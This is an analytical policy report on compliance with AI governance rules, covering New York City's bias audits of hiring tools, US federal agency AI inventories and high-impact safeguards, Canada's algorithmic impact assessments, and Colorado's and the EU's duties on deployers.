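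The ratio can also change sharply with a single selection when a group is small. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives them a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does, but they must still report the group's size and selection rate.

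When a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This can miss the bias that matters most to applicants. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median. The ratio of the two shares is 1.0, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers and 16 of them are men, women get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate.

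Employers that use the same tool can also share one audit based on their combined data, provided each has contributed its own. Suppose the shared data cover 5,000 men and 5,000 women. One employer supplied 100 of each and selected 50 of the men and 25 of the women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's was 0.5. The other employers selected 50% of men and 46% of women. The combined ratio is 0.91, and the first employer can post it. Sharing gives auditors enough data to work with, but applicants learn little from the result about the employer they are applying to.

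### The search for audit reports

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices in the fall of 2023 as a job seeker might. Each student spent up to 30 minutes on an employer, searching its website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. The researchers then checked what the students had found and emailed employers to ask about anything they had missed.

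| Employers | Number | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in the city | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs in the city | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates or are known for their internships, and the researchers had added employers they already knew had posted an audit. The share among all employers in the city was probably lower than the 5% in the sample. However, the students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice an employer sent by email.

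The search also tested the law's main idea, that applicants will use the published results to choose where to apply. Students often clicked through 17 pages or more without finding anything. The reports they did find were tables of ratios with hardly any explanation. If trained students looking for these reports mostly found none, ordinary applicants will rarely see them.

More reports have appeared since. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they could find by early November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits. That is still very few for a city with many thousands of employers.

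### Null compliance

The data don't show that about 95% of these employers broke the law. An employer with no report on its website may not use a hiring tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may not know about the law or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have an audit that it has chosen not to publish, or have posted one where it is hard to find. Some of these employers are violating the law and others aren't, but outsiders can't tell which.

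Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that the public can't tell whether the employer has complied. Researchers can count the employers that visibly comply, but they can't calculate a compliance rate because they don't know how many employers the law covers. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them, which may be true of all 23.

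Even an employer that posts an audit may not be covered by the law. One company published its report with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool didn't meet the law's definition. Some employers presumably post audits they don't need, to be safe or to look good.

One reply did describe a change in conduct. A company said that it used such tools elsewhere but, to comply, did not use them for jobs in New York City. This helped applicants only if the company's recruiters are fairer than its software, and no law requires an audit of the recruiters.

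### Where the bad results went

Of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine fell short of the four-fifths (0.8) threshold. But auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work*, a companion study, said that in their experience many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of it. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then decided not to post the audit.

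Employers have good reason to withhold their audit reports. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue, or lead the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to investigate. An employer that withholds the report risks only a city fine, and only if someone notices that the report is missing. This is an especially severe case of Garrett and Mitchell's compliance trap, because the law requires the firm to publish the damaging document. Unlike a plant in Gujarat, a New York employer doesn't need a false report, because it can commission an honest audit and leave it unpublished.

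Wright and colleagues can't prove that this explains the missing bad results. They know of one employer that took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups and didn't answer their questions, but it may have stopped using the tool. If many employers dropped tools that did badly, the law would be working, and the published reports would look just as favorable. The auditors' account is hard to check, and auditors would gain from stricter rules, but they are among the few people who have seen the unpublished results.

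### What auditors say about the data

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other specialists between July and December 2023. Calculating an impact ratio is easy, but many of the auditors had trouble getting the data. The law requires employers to obtain the audit but doesn't require vendors, who often hold the records, to hand them over. Some vendors cited trade secrets, and nondisclosure agreements between vendors and employers also made the data harder to get. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor".

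Auditors also have a lot of freedom to choose which records to use. The city lets an employer limit the data to one period or region if the summary explains why. A bad-faith auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", one auditor said, adding that their own firm would never do so. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the broader point that the rules let auditors decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

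Some employers don't record applicants' race or sex, and a few told auditors that their tools therefore couldn't be biased. The city forbids auditors to guess these characteristics, but interviewees said some infer them from names anyway. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women because about half the population is, so an impact ratio based on its figures would be meaningless.

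The interviewees disagreed about who counts as an independent auditor. The city's rule excludes anyone who works for the employer or vendor, helped develop the tool or has a financial interest in either company, but the city doesn't approve or license auditors. For some early audits, employers used another of their own departments, which the rule appears to forbid. Many auditors had worked with their clients before, and some also sold them advice on fixing problems. US law bans financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. But advice may be the most useful service a hiring auditor provides, since Local Law 144 doesn't require anyone to fix a biased tool.

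A few auditors did see benefits inside companies. One said clients went through something like the stages of grief, first insisting they must have sent the wrong data and eventually accepting the result. Another said that describing how the tool works in one document encouraged staff outside the technical team to give their views on it. If an employer fixes its tool after a bad audit but never publishes the audit, applicants benefit without researchers hearing about it. However, these are the auditors' impressions from the law's first six months, and no one has counted how often such fixes happen.

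### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits government agencies, published a review of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and received two in the whole period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). Part of the problem was 311, the city's general information line. When state auditors called it to complain about a hiring tool, 75% of their calls never reached the department. Someone at 311 told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

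A working phone line might not have helped much, because the department asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool. The applicants with the strongest complaint are those who got no notice, and they wouldn't know that a tool was used.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. The department had mostly not used its own investigation procedures or asked the city's technology office for help. Nobody has fully investigated the 17, so some may turn out not to be violations.

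How the department chose the companies may matter more than the difference between 1 and 17. It took the 32 companies from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of employers with published audits. The review therefore covered only employers that had made some effort to comply, and could not have caught one that had posted no audit.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources forced it to depend on complaints. The first claim is weak because two complaints and a review of 32 employers with published audits could hardly have revealed widespread violations. The second is more credible because Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the commissioner, had told the city council that her agency wasn't expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera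 Mayuga*, 2025).

The department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted one. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better records, more help from the technology office and closer checks of audits. But it declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violators without a complaint, and it wouldn't commit to investigating all 17 potential violations. These proposals were the most likely to reveal what employers with no published audit are doing. Timko and Schmidt work for a consulting firm that sells these audits and would gain from tougher enforcement, but their account of the findings matches DLA Piper's.

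According to Timko and Schmidt, the state's auditors found that the law allows the department to investigate on its own initiative, but that the department rarely did so. Wright and colleagues had written in 2024 that the law gave the department no such power.

### Enforcement and new laws in 2026

In 2026, Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner under Mayor Zohran Mamdani and got more money, more staff and a new research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to list their hiring tools before the department contacts them. In the fall, Levine said that the city's AI strategy would emphasize enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). His early priorities also include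 pricing and subscriptions, so it is unclear how much of the new money will go to checking hiring tools.

The duties haven't changed much, if at all. In August, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still described the same annual audit, public summary and notice. In May, a council member proposed an AI oversight office within the department, with an online portal for complaints. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect city employees. The study won't cover private employers.

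Connecticut drew on New York City's law for its own rules on hiring tools, which take effect in October 2027, but left out the audit requirement. Employers will have to tell applicants about a tool and how it uses their data. They won't have to test it for bias, though a court hearing a discrimination claim may consider whether they did.

### Whether hiring became fairer

No study has yet shown whether Local Law 144 made hiring fairer. The published impact ratios can't show this even if they improve every year, because employers choose which reports to post and auditors have considerable discretion over the data. Ratios from every tool in the city would be better evidence but still incomplete, because when an employer replaces an audited tool with a biased recruiter, applicants are worse off but the tool's ratio disappears from the data.

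A good test would track applicants rather than tools. Employers and vendors have records of who applied and who got an interview, often from before July 2023. A researcher could use these records in a difference-in-differences analysis, comparing jobs in New York City with similar jobs at the same companies' offices in, say, New Jersey. The city would probably have to compel employers to share the data, and it would also need a register of hiring tools, including tools that employers consider exempt. Otherwise, a null result could mean only that few employers had followed the law.

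Researchers could also send employers matched fictitious applications that differ only in whether the name suggests a man or a woman, or a Black or a white applicant. This method doesn't require employers' cooperation, and it detects bias by both software and recruiters. Researchers can no longer do this for the period before 2023, but if the department starts enforcing the law seriously, they could send applications before and after that change.

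Both designs could miss a real benefit because vendors usually sell the same tool across the country. If a vendor fixed its product because of New York's audits, hiring would become fairer in New Jersey too, and the comparison would show no difference.

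## Chief AI officers and AI reviews in government

Nobody knows what share of New York employers obey the hiring-tool law, because there is no record of which employers use such tools. US federal agencies have to publish a list of their AI uses every year, so outsiders should at least be able to see what the rules cover. The government has also told these agencies to appoint AI officers and review their riskier systems. Agencies can do all this without producing useful information, and even useful information may not change what they do. There is a fair amount of evidence on whether agencies complied, but much less on whether they changed their conduct.

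### What federal agencies must do

The current duties come from an April 3, 2025 memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. Each agency had 60 days to name a chief AI officer. About two dozen major agencies also had 90 days to convene an AI governance board, chaired by a deputy secretary or similar official, with the chief AI officer as vice-chair. At least once a year, agencies must send OMB an inventory of their AI uses and publish a version of it. The Defense Department and intelligence agencies are exempt from the inventory requirement.

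The memo has stricter rules for "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's rights, safety or access to public services. The agency must test the system and write an impact assessment before using it. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. After that, the agency must monitor the system, train the people who operate it, keep it under human oversight, collect feedback and, where appropriate, let people appeal.

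Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document all this, and had to stop using any high-impact system that fell short. But there are several ways around the requirements:

- Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them.
- The chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct the agency's work. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and recertify it every year.
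- The memo presumes that certain uses, such as hiring and detecting benefit fraud, are high-impact, but an agency can decide in writing that a particular system isn't.

### Earlier deadlines

An executive order first required the inventories in December 2020, and Congress later wrote the requirement into law. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Lawrence, Cui and Ho checked how well agencies had followed this order, as well as an earlier order on AI and a 2020 law. They searched public sources in late 2022 and could verify that the government had carried out fewer than 40% of 45 requirements. For 26 of the requirements they couldn't tell either way, so the true figure may be higher.

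They also looked for inventories from 220 agencies and found none for 168. Some of these agencies may have had no AI to report, and the order didn't specify whether they still had to file. But nearly half of the agencies known to use machine learning hadn't filed either. The housing department filed an inventory that listed no uses of AI, although an earlier study had found some.

Agencies did even worse on a separate duty to publish plans for regulating AI. Of the 41 agencies that probably had to publish a plan, only five did. The Energy Department's plan had "None" in every section.

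OMB issued its first memo on AI officers and safeguards in March 2024, under President Biden. By that July, at least 57 agencies had appointed a chief AI officer, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. Agencies were supposed to have the safeguards in place by December 1, 2024, but OMB could grant extensions, according to Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government’s Use of AI*. OMB gave 206 uses an extra year, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*. The Trump administration's memo replaced the Biden one, kept most of the safeguards and set the new deadline, so agencies had about two years' notice of most of these safeguards rather than one.

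### Whether agencies met the 2026 deadline

More agencies now file inventories of their AI uses. Lawrence and colleagues found that only 17 of 78 parent agencies had filed one in 2022, while about 40 agencies appear in the 2025 inventory. Those agencies reported about 3,600 uses, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

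That increase is a poor measure of how much more AI the government uses. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it had begun to include research projects, a spokesperson said. NASA accounts for more than a quarter of the government-wide increase.

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by April 2026 and compared their answers with their inventories:

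| Agency | What it had done around the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the safeguard fields for 90 high-impact uses and took four others out of use |
| Labor | Said it had paused or stopped any use that fell short |
| NASA | Said it had removed uses that fell short, but its one high-impact use had no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact use, and gave no information on appeals for the other two |
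| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabeled one use as not high-impact, and hadn't met all the requirements for the one still in operation |
| Energy | Relabeled both of the high-impact uses it had in operation |
| Commerce, Health, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Posted no update |

Some agencies were still far behind in the fall. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that an inspector general found the Small Business Administration hadn't convened its AI board, finished its AI strategy or written a policy on generative AI. The agency had also published no AI inventory for 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*.

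Inspectors at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) checked the files for five AI uses and found no documents on testing for four of them. Managers said that staff had checked the data but hadn't prioritized documenting it. The IRS promised to complete impact assessments by November 2026 for the high-impact systems it was already using, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026). That date is seven months after the deadline, which implies that the agency kept running some of these systems without a complete assessment.

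AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts the safeguards recorded in OMB's combined file, which lists 445 high-impact uses. Agencies reported a completed impact assessment for 37 of them and one in progress for 91. They left the field blank for the other 317. Only 16 uses had an established way to appeal.

A blank isn't necessarily a violation, because the 445 include systems that agencies haven't started using, which don't need the safeguards yet. Veterans Affairs, for instance, reports 215 high-impact uses and had only 90 in operation after the deadline. But the department told FedScoop that it had complied, which should mean 90 completed assessments at that department alone. Either its updated entries never reached OMB's file or many of them described unfinished work.

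### What outsiders can learn from the inventories

The inventories are incomplete even when an agency follows the rules. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reports in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the IRS had 126 active AI uses in June 2025 and could leave 65 of them out of its public list because they were too sensitive or counted as research. At Homeland Security, an inspector general found 66 uses that the department had left out of its public reports without formally explaining why, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026).

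An entry can also contain everything the rules require but give little information about whether the system works. EconoTimes reports that GAO found the required information in Homeland Security's inventory. One entry covers Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration agents use to identify people from a photo of their face. Asked about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights, the department answered, "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." It gave no results and no error rate, so a reader can't tell how often the app identifies the wrong person.

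But the same entry discloses that Immigration and Customs Enforcement, whose agents use the app, doesn't test or evaluate the models behind it. The public might not have learned this otherwise. Inventories have also helped journalists. FedScoop could spot the relabeled systems only because it had an earlier inventory to compare with the new one. Names and descriptions change from year to year, so such comparisons would be easier if every agency gave each system a permanent ID, as the rules require.

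### What counts as high-impact

The safeguards are required only for uses labeled high-impact. In the 2025 inventory, agencies listed 110 uses that are presumed high-impact under the memo but that they had decided were not, about one for every four uses that kept the label.

Many agencies justified these decisions by arguing that the AI wasn't the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution researcher who analyzed the inventory, told FedScoop that this definition is "extremely narrow". The definition has much the same weakness as New York City's definition of a hiring tool, since an agency can usually point to a person who made the final decision. Homeland Security has a program called ELITE that pulls people's addresses from records for immigration officers. The department decided that the program wasn't high-impact because officers check the leads before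 acting. That check might not catch a wrong address, in which case officers could go to the wrong house.

Managers at the Small Business Administration interpreted the definition of high-impact even more leniently. The agency was testing a model to detect fraud in pandemic loans, and the managers told the inspector general that it wasn't high-impact even though it might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed. The pilot was also missing from the agency's public inventory.

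In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised agencies that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). OMB's memo, by contrast, presumes that AI used for hiring is high-impact. The two positions are compatible if recruiters make their own judgments, but an AI inventory doesn't show whether they do.

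Some exclusions seem reasonable. The two systems that the Energy Department relabeled were Microsoft's office assistant and a tool for building similar assistants, which probably don't decide much about anyone's rights. High-impact uses fell from about 16% of all reported uses in 2024, under the Biden administration's somewhat different categories, to 12% in 2025, but their number rose from roughly 340 to 445. Much of the fall in the share came from NASA's research projects. Without NASA, the 2025 figure is 14%.

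### What agencies stopped or changed

Federal agencies withdrew some systems around the deadline. The clearest case is Veterans Affairs, which took four of about 94 high-impact uses out of operation. The State Department retired one pilot, though its spokesperson said the department hadn't decommissioned anything. Labor and NASA said they had paused or removed uses that fell short but didn't identify them. Of the uses that can be identified, agencies withdrew five and relabeled three.

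The timing suggests that the deadline influenced the withdrawals. We don't know whether a review found a fault in any of the five systems, or whether the agency just didn't want to do the paperwork for a tool that few people used. Either would count as a change in conduct, but only the first would show that the review was effective. Veterans Affairs could put some of the systems back into use once it finishes their assessments. The public is worse off if a withdrawn tool was more accurate than the staff who took over its work.

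The 2025 inventory also lists 314 retired uses, about 9% of the total. Agencies routinely drop software when a contract ends or they find something better, so these retirements don't show that the reviews had an effect.

Agencies may also have fixed systems that they kept, for example by adding an appeal process or retraining a model. The inventories contain very little about this, and there seems to be no study of whether the safeguards reduced wrongful denials, mistaken identifications or any other harm. Agencies already have some of the data for such a study. For example, researchers could compare how many decisions people appealed and how many a benefits office reversed before and after it added the safeguards. They would have to account for easier appeals, which lead to more reversals even if the decisions are no worse.

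### Officers with two jobs and too few staff

OMB lets an agency name an existing official, such as its chief information officer, as chief AI officer if that person has significant expertise in AI. Eric Hysen was already Homeland Security's chief information officer when he became its first chief AI officer in 2023, and he kept both jobs. Charles Worthington was both chief AI officer and chief technology officer at Veterans Affairs.

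Making the chief information officer the AI officer as well has advantages, since that person already has staff, a budget and a say in what the agency buys. But they may then have to judge a system that their own office chose. The US memo suggests combining the roles, while European law treats a similar combination as a likely conflict of interest for a privacy officer. Having a separate person review each impact assessment should help, though the reviewer works for the same agency and could report to the same official. Nobody seems to have tested whether agencies with a full-time AI officer do better than those that combine the roles.

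Some offices are also understaffed. The Pentagon office that oversees the military's use of AI had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). In October, a technology official at the Agriculture Department said that staff cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable", according to *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026). Agencies need staff to provide human oversight, which is one of the required safeguards for high-impact uses.

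An officer's power can also weaken safeguards. Homeland Security's AI policy, which took effect in September 2026, lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on uses such as improper large-scale surveillance. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said in FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) that a waiver needs no independent review or public notice and never expires.

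Under the policy, waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's rules on reporting and yearly recertification should still apply when the officer waives one of OMB's own safeguards. It is less clear that they would apply to the department's other bans. There is no public evidence that the officer has used the new power. Still, the officer can allow what the rules forbid, whereas the risk officers who failed before the financial crisis mostly lacked the authority to stop something.

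Waivers have been rare so far. FedScoop found one at the Energy Department, where the chief AI officer had waived the independent review of a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons from past work. The department didn't need the waiver, because it didn't class the tool as high-impact. An agency can also avoid the requirements by relabeling a system or leaving the fields blank, which is less trouble than justifying a waiver to OMB, so the small number of waivers doesn't mean that agencies met the requirements.

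### Canada's impact assessments

Canada adopted a similar duty earlier. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in April 2019 and covers systems that federal departments use to make, or help make, administrative decisions about people. It requires a department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before putting a system into use, and to update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The US memo requires agencies to write assessments but does not require them to publish the results.

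The assessment is a questionnaire with dozens of scored questions. Some are about risk, such as how much a decision affects someone's health or income and whether the effects can be undone. Others are about precautions, such as whether the department has tested its data for bias. If the department earns at least 80% of the points for precautions, the tool takes 15% off the risk score. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, then determines the system's level: Level I up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75%, and Level IV above that.

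Suppose a system scores 110 of a possible 200 risk points, or 55%, which puts it in Level III. Good enough answers about precautions reduce the score to 93.5, or about 47%, which moves the system to Level II. It can then make decisions by itself, whereas at Level III a human has to make the final decision.

The precautions may well justify the lower level. But the department answers the questions about its own project, so it has a reason to answer generously. It can't reduce the level just by carrying out the measures that the level requires. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, only a new assessment with updated information can change the level.

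Canada links its score to specific duties, which is an advantage over New York City's audits because an employer can publish an audit and then ignore it. Because Canada has four levels, a department whose system moves down a level usually still has to apply some safeguards, whereas a US agency that successfully argues that a system is not high-impact avoids all the safeguards for that category.

Departments have published few assessments. In 2024, researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University in Ontario listed about 300 automated tools in use across the federal government, which had published fewer than 20 assessments by then. Most of the tools without a published assessment probably didn't violate the directive, because it doesn't cover tools that play no part in decisions about people, and it exempts systems from before April 2020 unless a department has changed them significantly.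 The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says that a significant modification requires a new assessment but a security patch doesn't. As in New York, no one outside the government can tell how many of the missing assessments the rules required.

Canada's government reviews the directive periodically and has found gaps in it. The *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation paper, lists the directive's scope, outside expert review and the timing of publication among the challenges. The *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposes covering more organizations. It also proposes having a senior official approve each assessment before publication, which would add a responsible person to the review Canada already required.

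These documents are mainly about improving the rules, and there seems to be no public count of systems that a Canadian department changed or abandoned because of an assessment. Published assessments couldn't provide that count, because a department has to publish only if it goes ahead with a system. If a department drops a bad idea because of an assessment, there may be no public record.

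## AI duties for deployers in Colorado, the European Union and California

Canada's directive binds only government departments. In 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a law requiring similar assessments from private companies that use AI to make important decisions. The law's term for an organization that uses such a system is "deployer". Governor Jared Polis signed the act despite "reservations". The state then postponed it and later replaced it before it took effect.

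### The Colorado act that never took effect

The 2024 act covered AI that was a "substantial factor" in decisions about jobs, housing, loans, health care and other important services. Deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent their systems from discriminating. Three duties were meant to make sure they did:

- **A risk-management program.** This is most like a corporate compliance program under the US sentencing guidelines, because having one brought a legal benefit. A company could show reasonable care by following a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, a law firm's summary.
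- **An impact assessment of each system.** This resembles Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment.
- **An annual review of each system for discrimination.** This resembles the yearly workforce comparison in federal contractors' affirmative action plans. Unlike New York City's bias audits, it didn't require an outside auditor.

A deployer that discovered discrimination also had to report it to the state attorney general.

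The act was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators failed to agree on amendments in 2025 and moved the date to June 2026. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued, arguing that parts of the act violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and the US Justice Department asked to join the case. Governor Polis signed the act's replacement on May 14, 2026. EPIC, a privacy group, notes in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the replacement removes many of the disputed provisions, so the courts may never rule on them.

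| Duty on deployers | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-management program | Yes | No |
| Impact assessment | Yes | No |
| Annual review for discrimination | Yes | No |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | No |
| Tell people about the system | Yes | Yes |
| Explain a decision that goes against someone | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Let people correct wrong data | Yes | Yes |
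| Offer human review | Yes, if technically feasible | Yes, if commercially reasonable |
| Keep records | Yes | Yes, for three years |

### What Colorado requires from 2027

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions made from January 1, 2027. A deployer must tell people that it uses an automated tool, much as New York employers must tell job applicants. Colorado deployers can meet this requirement with a prominent public notice.

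If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what role the tool played. The person can then ask for the tool's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of the personal data it used. The closest earlier parallel is the diversity manager who asked hiring managers to explain their choices. A diversity manager could compare many decisions and step in before a job offer went out, but a rejected applicant sees only one decision, after it has been made.

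People can also correct factual errors in their data, but not opinions, predictions or scores. If a tool gives a prospective tenant a low score because it has someone else's eviction on file, the tenant can have the eviction removed. But the tenant has no factual error to correct if the score is low because the tool lowers the scores of everyone from a certain neighborhood. The right to correct data has no close parallel in the older cases. Goodwin compares the new law to the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which lets people dispute mistakes in their credit reports.

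Human review resembles grievance procedures at US workplaces, since both let someone overrule the original decision. The reviewer must have training, consider the underlying evidence and not "default to the system output". These are good requirements, but a company must offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". An employer that has rejected 5,000 applicants for one job will probably argue that reviewing them all isn't reasonable. Employers that adopted grievance procedures had slightly fewer Black managers afterward, which isn't encouraging either.

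The record-keeping duty is most like California's requirement to have a written safety program, because a company can satisfy either with documents alone. After a complaint, the records could still help the attorney general reconstruct what happened.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. If a violation is fixable, the company usually gets 60 days to fix it before enforcement, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. For the first fiscal year, legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190, assuming the law would require 0.4 of a full-time employee. New York City's experience suggests this level of staffing won't uncover many violations.

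The attorney general must report the number of enforcement actions every January from 2028. The requirement expires on January 1, 2030, so it guarantees only two reports. Those counts will not show whether decisions became fairer.

### When a tool counts

New York employers and US federal agencies can avoid some duties by arguing that a person made the real decision. Colorado's law covers a tool if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, so that argument is harder to make there.

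The attorney general's draft rules of October 6, 2026 would make it harder still. They presume that a tool influenced a decision if its output concerned the person, the decision-maker looked at it, and the decision matched it. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that this confuses correlation with causation. A careful reviewer may independently reach the same conclusion as the tool, and will do so more often if the tool is accurate.

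The objection is reasonable, but a company can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the reviewer independently considered substantial information. The rule puts the burden of proof on the party that has the evidence. The drawback is that companies will write down more about how they reached each decision, and some of those notes will be boilerplate.

The attorney general must adopt final rules on explanations, correction and human review by January 1, 2027, the day the duties begin. The attorney general has said enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw points out that this promise isn't binding and asks for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties. Consumer groups, including EPIC, asked for stronger rules.

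### Arguments for and against dropping the assessments

Supporters of the change worried that the 2024 act would burden companies and slow the use of AI. The act would have required assessments even for systems that harmed no one, and most of those assessments would have stayed in company files. Evidence from older fields gives this argument some support. In California, citing an employer just for having no written safety program had no detectable effect on injuries. The new law at least gives something useful to the person who lost the job or the apartment. How much money the change saves is hard to estimate. Crenshaw complains that the state hasn't published a quantitative estimate of the cost of even the new rules.

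EPIC objects that the legislature removed important safety and testing requirements. The strongest argument for these requirements is that discrimination often shows up only in a pattern of decisions. Suppose a tool rejects 40% of qualified white applicants and 60% of equally qualified Black applicants. Every rejected applicant could get an accurate explanation and still be unable to tell that the tool was biased. A company that compared the two rates would see the disparity immediately.

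Individual review also fixes few mistakes unless many people use it. If a tool wrongly rejects 1,000 people, reviews correct 25 of those mistakes when 5% of the people request one and half of those requests succeed. Testing the tool before use might have prevented most of the 1,000 mistakes.

But the 2024 act didn't guarantee good tests. Companies would have tested their own systems and had to report any discrimination they found to the attorney general, which gave them a reason not to look too closely. This is the compliance trap that Garrett and Mitchell describe. The change therefore removed some useful testing and some cosmetic compliance, but we can't tell how much of each because no company had to complete an annual review under the act.

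### Whether liability will preserve the dropped practices

Goodwin argues that companies may keep testing anyway because the new law requires courts hearing discrimination claims to divide responsibility between the developer and the deployer according to their fault. Neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own acts to the other, although both can still buy insurance. A company that tested its tool carefully could cite the testing as evidence that it was less at fault.

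Suppose a court awards $1 million for discrimination by a hiring tool and finds the vendor 60% at fault. Before the new law, the vendor would have paid nothing if its contract made the employer responsible for everything. Now it pays $600,000. This gives the vendor a much stronger reason to test the tool, which is useful because the vendor usually knows it best. But the employer's share falls from $1 million to $400,000, which weakens its reason to test.

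There are several reasons to doubt that liability will replace the old duties:

- Employers were already liable for discrimination. Even so, auditors in New York said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fell short of the four-fifths threshold.
- The compliance trap remains, because a test that finds bias can help a plaintiff.
- Applicants rarely have enough information to sue. The new notices will tell them that a company used a tool, but not how it treated other people.
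- In Kalev and Dobbin's research on US workplaces, thorough government reviews had larger and longer-lasting effects than lawsuits.

Companies may also keep the documents without doing what they describe. Edelman found that judges often accepted the mere existence of equal-opportunity structures as evidence of fair treatment, and they could treat a risk-management policy the same way. The new law makes this a little harder, because complying with it is not a defense against a discrimination claim.

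Large companies will probably keep some form of assessment, since other laws, including Colorado's privacy act, may require one. Companies that would have tested only because the 2024 act required it are the most likely to stop, and they are also the ones whose conduct the act was most likely to change. Goodwin advises companies on AI governance, so it has an interest in their continuing to want that advice.

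### Duties on deployers in the European Union

The EU has kept its assessment and oversight duties but postponed them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act a few days before most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply. The stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national regulators weren't ready.

| Duty on deployers | What the 2026 regulation changed | When it applies |
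|---|---|---|
| Human oversight of high-risk systems | The date | December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit; August 2, 2028 for systems in regulated products |
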